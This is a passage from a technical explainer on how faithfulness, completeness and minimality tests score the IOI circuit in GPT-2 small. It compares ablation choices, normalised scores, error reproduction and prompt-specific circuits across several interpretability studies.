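The 26 intact heads recompute their outputs from a residual stream that now contains the means, so they can behave differently than in the full model. The MLPs, which the test leaves in place, also respond to the changed stream, so the 87% is the score of the 26 heads plus every MLP in the model.

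A small gap isn't enough to identify the right circuit. Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit with half as many heads as the full one, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference, which probably offsets some of the drop from leaving out the other heads.

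The circuit's score varies even within the paper. An appendix table for the minimality tests lists a logit difference of 2.62 for what appears to be the same circuit with nothing removed, which would be 74% of the model's 3.56.

### Six choices behind one number

Miller and colleagues break down a faithfulness test into six choices:

| Choice | Options | IOI faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
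| Component | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising |
| Set to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The number of branches, or complete paths from input to output, grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. Researchers also choose a measure, and could use accuracy or a distance between probability distributions instead of the logit difference.

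The last two choices in the table combine into four tests. In a normal run, knocking out the circuit should destroy performance, and knocking out everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring performance back, and restoring everything else should not. Knocking out everything else and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough on its own, but restoring the circuit also lets heads outside it receive the restored outputs and pass the information on. Knocking out everything else in a normal run, as the IOI study does, blocks those routes.

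In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues found the circuit's heads by patching paths with activations from a paired ABC prompt, but scored the circuit by knocking out nodes, replacing their outputs with means over ABC prompts. The search produced claims about specific connections, such as the one from induction head 5.5 to the values of the S-inhibition heads. But the faithfulness test keeps the whole output of head 5.5 at S2, where any later head can read it. A name mover that attends to S2 could use this output directly, although the circuit includes no such connection.

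The linear toy network from the description of path patching shows how much this can matter. In that network, *r* = *h* + *p*, and the score is *h* + *p* + *r* = 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Suppose the replacement values are all 0 and a researcher claims that the circuit is *h* → *r* → output.

- The node test replaces only *p*. Then *r* is 2, and the score is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, or 67%.
- The edge test also cuts the direct connection from *h* to the output, because the circuit doesn't include it. The score is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, or 33%.

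Here the node test gives a higher score because it keeps a helpful connection that the researcher never claimed. If the output subtracts *h* instead of adding it, the full score is −2 + 1 + 3 = 2. The node test then gives −2 + 0 + 2 = 0, or 0%, and the edge test gives 2, or 100%. Which test gives the higher score depends on whether the unclaimed connections raise or lower the score.

### Testing the IOI circuit again

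Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time and scored the IOI circuit again:

| Change | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Knock out edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use ABC resamples instead of ABC means | Lower |
| Ablate at every position instead of using the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
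| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Substantially higher |

The edge result is the most troubling for the original claim. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as connections between heads at particular positions, so an edge test at those positions matches their hypothesis best. The median score in that test was well over 100%, possibly because the connections missing from the circuit mostly lower the logit difference, for example by feeding the negative name movers.

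Edge tests don't always give higher scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) automatically searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. They scored each circuit twice, first keeping only the edges the search selected, and then keeping every outgoing edge of any part with at least one selected edge. The second, looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In their circuits the unselected edges mostly helped, as in the first version of the toy network.

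Traces of particular names that remain in an average over few prompts may explain both the results for resampling and those for the size of the ABC set. A resample is like an average over one prompt, so if leftover names disturb the circuit, its score should be lowest with a resample and rise as the average covers more prompts. Miller and colleagues found this pattern. The drop in score from means to resamples was statistically clear when they knocked out nodes (p = 0.00001) but not when they knocked out edges.

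The paper's appendix prints all 15 templates in the BABA order and explains that swapping the first two names gives the ABBA versions. A researcher who copied the templates could easily overlook the swap, and would then get a higher score for the same circuit.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Wang and colleagues average the logit differences over all prompts and then divide the circuit's average by the model's. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose there are only two prompts:

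| | Model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | |

The ratio of the averages is 2.5 / 2.75 = 91%, so the circuit seems slightly weaker than the model. The average of the ratios is (80% + 200%) / 2 = 140%, so the circuit seems much stronger. The circuit differs from the model by 1.0 on the first prompt and by 0.5 on the second, but the second difference is much larger as a percentage of the model's value.

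The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the percentages, in which each prompt's weight is the model's logit difference:

(5.0 × 80% + 0.5 × 200%) / 5.5 = 91%

The average of the ratios gives every prompt equal weight. It can be higher than the ratio of the averages only if the circuit tends to recover a larger percentage on prompts where the model's preference is weak. Miller and colleagues' result therefore implies that the IOI circuit does this, at least on the prompts that dominate the average of the ratios.

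If faithfulness is scored on each prompt and then averaged, a very small number of prompts may dominate the result. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5, the prompt's score is 5,000%. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. A score can also be negative when the circuit gives the right answer. If the right answer is "Mary", but the model slightly prefers "John" (−0.5) and the circuit slightly prefers "Mary" (+0.5), the score is −100%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's avoids both problems as long as the model does well on the task overall. Taking the median of the per-prompt scores limits the influence of extreme prompts.

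### What a score above 100% means

A score above 100% means that the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names is larger for the circuit than for the model. Such a circuit does better on the task but matches the model less closely than one that scores 100%, so 120% is no more faithful than 80%. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| is the same for both scores, so it doesn't show whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's.

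The simplest reason a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's is that the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, or 114% of the model's. The gap between the circuit and the model was then 0.51, close to the 0.46 they report for the whole circuit.

The harmful parts don't have to be individual heads that a researcher could identify. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer heads, also reports scores above 1. It explains that replacing activations with those from another prompt can remove distracting pathways outside the circuit, which increases the model's preference for the right answer.

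### Subtracting a baseline

Dividing F(C) by F(M) assumes that a circuit with no useful parts would score 0. Later studies measure this baseline and subtract it:

normalised faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, in which the researcher knocks out everything the test allows. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means it matches the model.

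The baseline depends on the replacement value. Suppose a researcher resamples from IOI prompts with the two names swapped. The empty circuit then gives the swapped prompt's answer and scores about −3.56. A circuit that scores 0 has recovered nothing by the original formula, but by the normalised one it has covered half the distance:

(0 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 0.5

Miller and colleagues found a large shift of this kind in a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything with mean activations, the model was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations resampled from another prompt instead, it was right 0% of the time, because that prompt always named a player of a different sport.

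For the IOI circuit with ABC means, the baseline should be close to 0. If every head outputs its mean, the residual stream at END is the same for all prompts from a template, whatever names they contain. The model may still favour some names, but the dataset draws IO and S at random from the same list, so these preferences cancel out over many prompts. Normalising should therefore leave the 87% almost unchanged.

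*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calculated normalised scores for this circuit and for three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC removes an edge if the model's output changes little without it, EAP-IG ranks edges using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. The last column uses optimal ablation, which replaces activations with the constants that do the least damage.

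| IOI circuit | Size | ABC mean | ABC resample | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The original circuit scores 0.956 with ABC means, compared with 0.87 in the IOI study. Since the baseline should be near 0, the difference probably comes from details such as the number of ABC prompts in each mean. Resampling lowers the score to 0.644. The replacement prompts here could differ in place and object as well as names, so the heads outside the circuit passed on more mismatched information than in a paired ABC resample. The 26 heads recover most of the logit difference under all three replacements, which supports the claim that they account for most of the model's IOI behavior. The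 share they leave out is far less certain, with estimates ranging from 4% to 36%.

The ranking of the circuits also changes with the ablation. Edge Pruning's circuit scores furthest from 1 with mean ablation and closest to 1 with resample ablation, partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose it. For both Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, they took the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 with resampling on a separate set of prompts. The original circuit's score comes from knocking out heads, while the other circuits' scores come from knocking out edges.

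As the table shows, normalised scores can still exceed 1. An extreme case is a Pythia-70M circuit that scored 3.48 in Hanna and Mueller's (2024) *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. The paper studies how models continue ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller attribute the score to features missing from the circuit that favour the opposite reading, and the score moved unevenly towards 1 as they added features. But they also averaged the ratios of individual prompts, and the dataset had only 24 sentences of this type, so a few sentences on which the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same could have inflated the result.

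*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides one average by the other. Both papers call their measure faithfulness and cite the same work by Marks and colleagues for it, so readers have to check the formula before comparing their scores.

### Matching the test to the claim

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form the researcher specifies. A circuit made of edges should be tested on its edges, and if it also specifies token positions, the test should use those positions. By this standard, the IOI study's node test was too loose because it did not check whether the listed connections were enough.

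They also argue that a different method might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit and a different account of the algorithm. This concern applies less to the IOI study than to automated searches. Wang and colleagues found their heads through path patching and examined them one group at a time, so a different faithfulness score would mainly have affected when they stopped looking. An algorithm that optimises the score, by contrast, will select whichever circuit scores highest under the chosen ablation.

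Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often a faithfulness score picks out the better of two circuits. They started with a 963-edge version of the IOI circuit and made altered circuits of the same size by swapping between one edge and 75% of the edges for others. They scored the original and each altered circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. To decide which circuit was really better, they counted how often each gave the same answer as the model on new prompts, always using resampling.

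The worse circuit scored higher in 33.9% of these comparisons with mean ablation, 4.4% with resample ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation. Resampling had an advantage because the final judgement also used it, but zero ablation did just as well without that advantage. Zero ablation is not always the best choice, though. On a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one, the worse circuit scored higher in 55.6% of comparisons with zero ablation and only 1.7% with mean ablation.

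Geng and colleagues argue that changing everything outside a circuit gives the parts inside it unfamiliar inputs, so a circuit can score well by coping with those inputs rather than by working as the model does. To test this, they took 100 comparisons from several tasks in which the worse circuit had scored better, and restored some of the model's normal signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the result when restored, including on prompts they had not used in the search. They tried up to 50 sets per case, some of which included most of the surrounding signals, so the high success rate is less surprising than it sounds. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough to reverse the result.

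Some of the six choices have no option that is right for every task. Researchers can keep the circuit fixed and vary the test, as Li and colleagues did with the heads they found in Pythia-410M. If a claim holds under several replacements, it depends less on any one of them.

Miller and colleagues also ask researchers to describe their whole procedure, and Zhang and colleagues add that the description should include the number of prompts and the size of the circuit. For the IOI study, a full description would be that 26 heads at specified positions, together with all the MLPs, recover 87% of the mean logit difference on a mix of ABBA and BABA prompts when researchers replace every other head output with its mean over about seven ABC prompts from the same template.

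## Comparing circuit and model prompt by prompt

The IOI study's 87% is a ratio of two averages, and averages can agree when individual predictions don't. Suppose a test uses four prompts and gives these logit differences:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

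This circuit recovers 100% of the model's average logit difference, but only because its differences from the model on individual prompts have opposite signs and cancel. On every prompt, the circuit's logit difference is at least 1.5 away from the model's. On prompt 4, the model prefers the wrong name and the circuit prefers the right one. The mean absolute difference between circuit and model is 1.75, since differences can't cancel when their signs are ignored.

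### The spread across prompts

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The percentage of the logit difference that it recovered had an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) of up to 50 points. For a prompt with the model's average logit difference of 3.56, 50 points is about 1.8 logits. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, the average may look good partly because very high scores offset very low ones.

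The most extreme scores are less worrying, because they can result from dividing by a logit difference close to 0. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that the worst scores for automatically discovered circuits tend to occur where the model's own response is small, and concluded that this variance is largely benign. This argument explains the outliers better than the interquartile range, which excludes them.

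In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) avoided the division by comparing the circuit's predictions with the model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit. They combined each of 1,000 IOI prompts with replacement activations from each of 1,000 other prompts, a million pairs in all. The mean divergence was 5.15, 1% of pairs exceeded 9.25, and the worst pair reached 14.64. For a circuit that completes a year with a later one, the worst pair's divergence was 5.31, about the same as the IOI mean.

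This test is stricter than the original. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the IOI circuit is meant to explain only the choice between two names. Most replacement prompts also mentioned a different place and object. Still, the worst cases often involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when such an object appears. Their dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit could do just as badly on others.

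Looking for bad cases takes more prompts than estimating an average, but the number is still practical. They calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small sometimes prefers the wrong name, and an explanation of how it chooses names should cover those prompts too. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the four IOI circuits that they had scored for faithfulness. They ran each circuit on all 884 prompts, out of 100,000, that the model got wrong and on a sample of 10,000 that it got right. For each group, they counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

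The results for Wang and colleagues' circuit were:

| Replacement | Normalised faithfulness | Same name when the model is right | Same name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ABC resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal ablation | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

With ABC means, the circuit looks almost perfect on average, but it gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. The model is wrong on less than 1% of prompts, so these cases barely affect any overall score. A rule that always output the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, slightly more than the circuit's 98.8%.

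Resampling appears to help mostly because it makes the circuit less accurate. At these rates, the resampled circuit would choose the wrong name on about 9,100 of 100,000 prompts, and the model would make the same mistake on only about 360 of them. With ABC means, the circuit would make about 630 mistakes, and the model would share about 130. This is why Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both agreement rates rather than only the gap between them. The gap can shrink because the circuit gets worse on prompts the model gets right.

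The three automatically discovered circuits did not do much better. With ABC means, they reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors, although the search methods were designed to match the model's full output, whether or not it was correct. The circuit that reproduced the most errors was also by far the largest.

One possible explanation is that errors occur on prompts where the model only slightly prefers one name. If the model prefers "John" by only 0.2 logits, a small disturbance can change the answer, whether or not the circuit has captured the right mechanism. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct prompts on which the model's margin between the two names was the same size to within 0.1 logits. They found a match for 805 of the 884 errors.

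Small margins don't fully explain the gap. If they did, the circuit would agree with the model equally often on both halves of a pair. With ABC means, the circuit agreed on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. With resampling, the rates were 71.3% and 40.0%, so small margins explain more of the gap there. The result for means would be expected if the circuit left out whatever lowers the margin on these prompts, because it would then keep its usual preference for the right name on both halves of the pair.

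The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an automatic search, the resulting circuits reproduced 37.0% of the errors instead of 9.3%, but agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads that would make Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduce more errors. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested those by adding them to the circuit, and kept the best set. The score rewarded reproducing errors and penalised both extra heads and lost agreement on correct prompts.

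The search added 63 nodes to the original 26. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts, and the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement hardly changed.

The researchers used two controls to test whether these particular heads mattered. Adding any heads makes a circuit more like the full model, so they first tried random additions with a similar structure. These circuits reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. For the second control, they added a constant to the original circuit's logit for the repeated name. Every IOI error is a preference for that name, so anything that favours it will reproduce some errors. They set the constant so that the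 original circuit matched the larger circuit's agreement on correct prompts, and it then reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

The added heads also helped with ABC resampling, although the search had used means. Error reproduction rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on correct prompts rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, however, agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.85 points with means, more than the researchers' 0.5-point limit.

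The researchers traced the 137 recovered errors to two kinds of missing information. The more common kind comes from the context, especially the object. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model prefers "Courtney". The added heads changed what the S-inhibition heads read at S2, which changed which name the name movers attended to. When the researchers patched only this change into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

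To test the role of the object, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. The larger circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of a bone or a snack matters.

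The second kind of missing information is about the correct name. Five heads in the first layer affect how the model represents that name, and this changes the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had not traced. Patching these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Path patching would also have missed most of the object's influence, because paired ABC prompts keep the original object. But the ABC means used in the faithfulness test remove information about the object from every head outside the circuit. The circuit can therefore correctly capture how the model detects a repeated name without explaining why the model gives a particular wrong answer.

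### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design prompts on which the model should perform worse. If the model identifies the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. For example, they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%.

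As a control, the researchers gave the extra sentence to John, so that his name appeared three times and the other name once. The model then preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, which rules out the extra sentence alone as the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

The result also raises a problem for the three-step rule. If the model struck out every repeated name, it would have no name left, yet it still preferred the right one on more than three-quarters of the prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the circuit behaves the same way. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names appear twice. Their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears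 three times. They generated 200 prompts of each type:

| Prompt type | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse on the new prompts, as expected, but the circuit did well on all of them because the knockout itself indicates the correct answer. The faithfulness test keeps the duplicate token and induction heads intact only at S2, the second "John", and replaces their outputs with means at the second "Mary". The later heads therefore receive the signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is too.

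Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. It is clear in S-inhibition head 8.6, which divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention in the circuit. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually still gets the answer right.

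On standard prompts, a name repeats only at S2, so the original test could not have revealed this problem. The researchers' choice of positions had already built the location of the repeat into the circuit. When Nainani and colleagues restored 10 connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. On TripleIO prompts, restoring 20 connections brought it to 0.97, or 79% of the model's.

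They also repeated the path patching search on the new prompts, and it again picked out the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. All 26 heads of the original circuit appear in the new circuits, which share 92% and 85% of their edges with it. The edge overlap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it. The repeated search is stronger evidence of reuse.

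It is only partly clear how the model selects which repeated name to avoid. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the correct name comes first in the prompt. Previous token head 2.2 often responds mainly to the name that comes first. Nainani and colleagues therefore suggest that this head is one of the places where the model selects between the two names.

### Different circuits for different prompts

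Name order matters even in ordinary IOI prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, needs only one normal run and no second prompt. For a head that attends strongly to some word, it does the following:

1. Split the attention score into contributions, each from one earlier part of the model writing in one direction that the head reads.
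2. Rank the contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
3. Remove them from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Keep the removed contributions as the head's inputs, and repeat the procedure for the heads that supplied them.

They then grouped prompts whose circuits shared many of the same connections and directions. In GPT-2 small, the prompts separated cleanly into ABBA and BABA, and which of the 15 sentence templates a prompt used made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the prompts grouped by template wording instead.

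Many heads received similar signals in both of GPT-2 small's prompt groups, but name mover 9.9 did not. In BABA prompts, where the correct name comes second, four heads marked that name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at END, which led head 9.9 to attend to the name. In ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, the signals were vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. They fit the earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues that GPT-2 small tracks which side of "and" a name is on.

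Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method, which scores edges using gradients. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and report that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates on IOI and two other tasks. The clearest case was subject-verb agreement, where the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

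A good average score doesn't rule this out. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box, and ran an automatic search on the mixture. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on either task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Only 2% of its edges were in neither separate circuit, so the search had mostly combined the two circuits into one.

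Rai and colleagues then tested variants of a single task. Their IOI variants changed the number of people, the grammar or the type of name, for example by using single letters as names. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it worked on another variant nearly as well as that variant's own circuit did. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of variants. Only one of the two circuits transferred in six pairs, and neither did in the seventh.

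### Several mechanisms or one

Circuits can differ even when the model is doing the same computation. Automatic searches often have to choose between edges that do the same job, and a small change in the prompts can change which ones they pick. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 75 of their token-copying circuits, some found with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits had different edges, but they usually worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest of the five models, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with new tokens of the same frequency also gave different edges.

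Their tests can detect real differences between circuits. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and answering from memory. In six models where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts, the circuits differed in both edges and behaviour.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether their ABBA and BABA circuits work on each other's prompts. Without that test, the clusters show that the model uses different connections, but not that it uses a different algorithm. Even the contrast at head 9.9 could have a simpler explanation, since a single mechanism would have to give the S-inhibition heads' position signal different values in ABBA prompts, where the name to avoid comes second, and BABA prompts, where it comes first.

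But the evidence for one mechanism comes from a different kind of comparison. Changing how common the tokens are doesn't change the structure of the prompt, whereas swapping the names changes which position holds the answer. The copying study also did not test for differences between token positions or within the signals that a head receives, which is where the ABBA and BABA circuits differ. The transfer failures in GPT-2 small are harder to explain as noise, because they are differences in performance and are larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. But most of them were in one direction only, which could mean that one variant's circuit contains most of the other's.

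For the original IOI prompts, the evidence best supports a shared set of heads whose inputs depend on name order. Shared heads are weak evidence that the model uses a single algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are consistent within most tasks, but that removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. A more direct test would extract separate circuits from ABBA and BABA prompts, including the signals between heads, and score each circuit on the other name order.

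## Testing for missing and unnecessary parts: completeness and minimality

A circuit can match the model on ordinary prompts and still leave out parts that the model would use if others failed. Wang and colleagues found that backup heads took over the copying when the name movers were knocked out, so they added two tests. The completeness test checks for missing parts by knocking out the same parts of the circuit and the model and comparing the results. The minimality test checks that each part of the circuit affects performance in at least one version of the circuit with other parts knocked out.

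### Damaging the circuit and the model together

Let K be any set of parts from the circuit C. The researcher knocks out K in both the circuit and the full model M, and measures the gap between them:

incompleteness score = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, and C ∖ K means C without K. The circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. When K is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit can't be complete.

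To show why this test is needed, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C1 and C2, running side by side. The model gives the right answer if either one works, which makes this a logical OR. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gaps are:

| Claimed circuit | Knocked out | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
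| C1 | C1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 and C2 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C1 and C2 | C1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C1 and C2 | C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who found only C1 would get a perfect faithfulness score. The omission shows up only when they knock out C1 and the model still does the task using C2. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates. But parts that do different jobs in general can do the same job on a narrow set of prompts.

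In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván call whether a circuit should have to include its substitutes a design decision with arguments on both sides. Someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 small normally completes IOI sentences could leave out a head that does nothing until another fails, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do after an edit would need to include it.

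### Searching for the largest gap

The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so there are 2^26, or about 67 million, possible sets K. Wang and colleagues couldn't test them all, and chose sets in three ways:

- ten sets drawn at random from the circuit
- each whole class of heads, such as all the name movers
- sets built up one head at a time by a greedy search for large gaps

They report small gaps for the random sets and the whole classes. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is clearly incomplete by this test. The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.

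Each step of the greedy search draws ten random heads from the circuit and adds one of them to K. The researchers ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the largest gaps, including sets from partway through a run. The paper lists four, with these members from each class:

| Class | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2 | 4.11 | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2 |
| Duplicate token | – | – | – | 3.0 |
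| Induction, including fuzzy | 5.5, 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| S-inhibition | – | 8.6 | – | – |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.9 | – | 9.9 |
| Negative name movers | – | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name movers | – | – | – | 11.2 |

Each of the four sets mixes heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing. All four include at least one induction head and at least one previous token head. The circuit may leave out other ways the model detects a repeated name, but four sets are too few to tell.

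The search rule printed in the paper's appendix also doesn't match its stated aim. It adds the head whose removal changes the circuit's score the most, regardless of the effect on the full model. Suppose removing head *a* lowers both the circuit's and the model's scores by 2, while removing head *b* lowers the circuit's score by 1 and leaves the model's unchanged. The printed rule picks *a*, which creates no gap between the two scores, although *b* would create a gap of 1. If the researchers ran the rule as printed, a search that chose the head that most increased the gap at each step might have found sets with a gap larger than 3.09.

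For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on their naive circuit, which leaves out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads.

| | Full circuit (26 heads) | Naive circuit (13 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets and whole classes | Small gaps | Large gaps |
| Greedy search | Gaps up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

The naive circuit fails the easier completeness tests, which knock out random sets of heads or whole classes, because it has no backup heads. If a researcher knocks out its three name movers, the circuit has no dedicated copying heads left, while the full model still has its backups. The argument for the larger circuit therefore depends on these tests, since the naive circuit is more faithful and the greedy search finds large gaps in both circuits.

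### Finding a setting in which each part matters

Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, which is padding the circuit with irrelevant parts. For each part *v*, the researcher looks for a set K of other parts in the circuit that makes this score high:

minimality score = |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C ∖ K)|

To test whether a part *v* is needed, the researchers first knock out a set *K* of other parts of the circuit, then knock out *v* as well, and measure how much the second step changes the circuit's score. The circuit is minimal if every part has some *K* for which this change is large.

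The OR example shows why K is needed. In the circuit made of C1 and C2, removing a part of C1 changes nothing as long as C2 works. Every part would therefore seem unnecessary if tested on the intact circuit, even though removing all of them would destroy the behaviour. If K is C2, only C1 is left, and removing any essential part of C1 breaks the circuit. Both halves can therefore stay, as completeness requires.

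For head 9.9, Wang and colleagues left K empty. Removing the head lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, a change of 0.36, or about 10% of the full model's 3.56.

Backup head 9.0 needed a much larger K, made up of the negative name movers and all the other regular and backup name movers. Removing K lowered the logit difference to 0.45, and also removing 9.0 lowered it to 0.41. This change of 0.04, about 1% of the full model's score, is tied with head 11.9's for the smallest in the circuit.

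For most of the other heads, K is the rest of the head's own class, so *v* is the last member left. The appendix therefore also shows how the circuit does without each of these classes:
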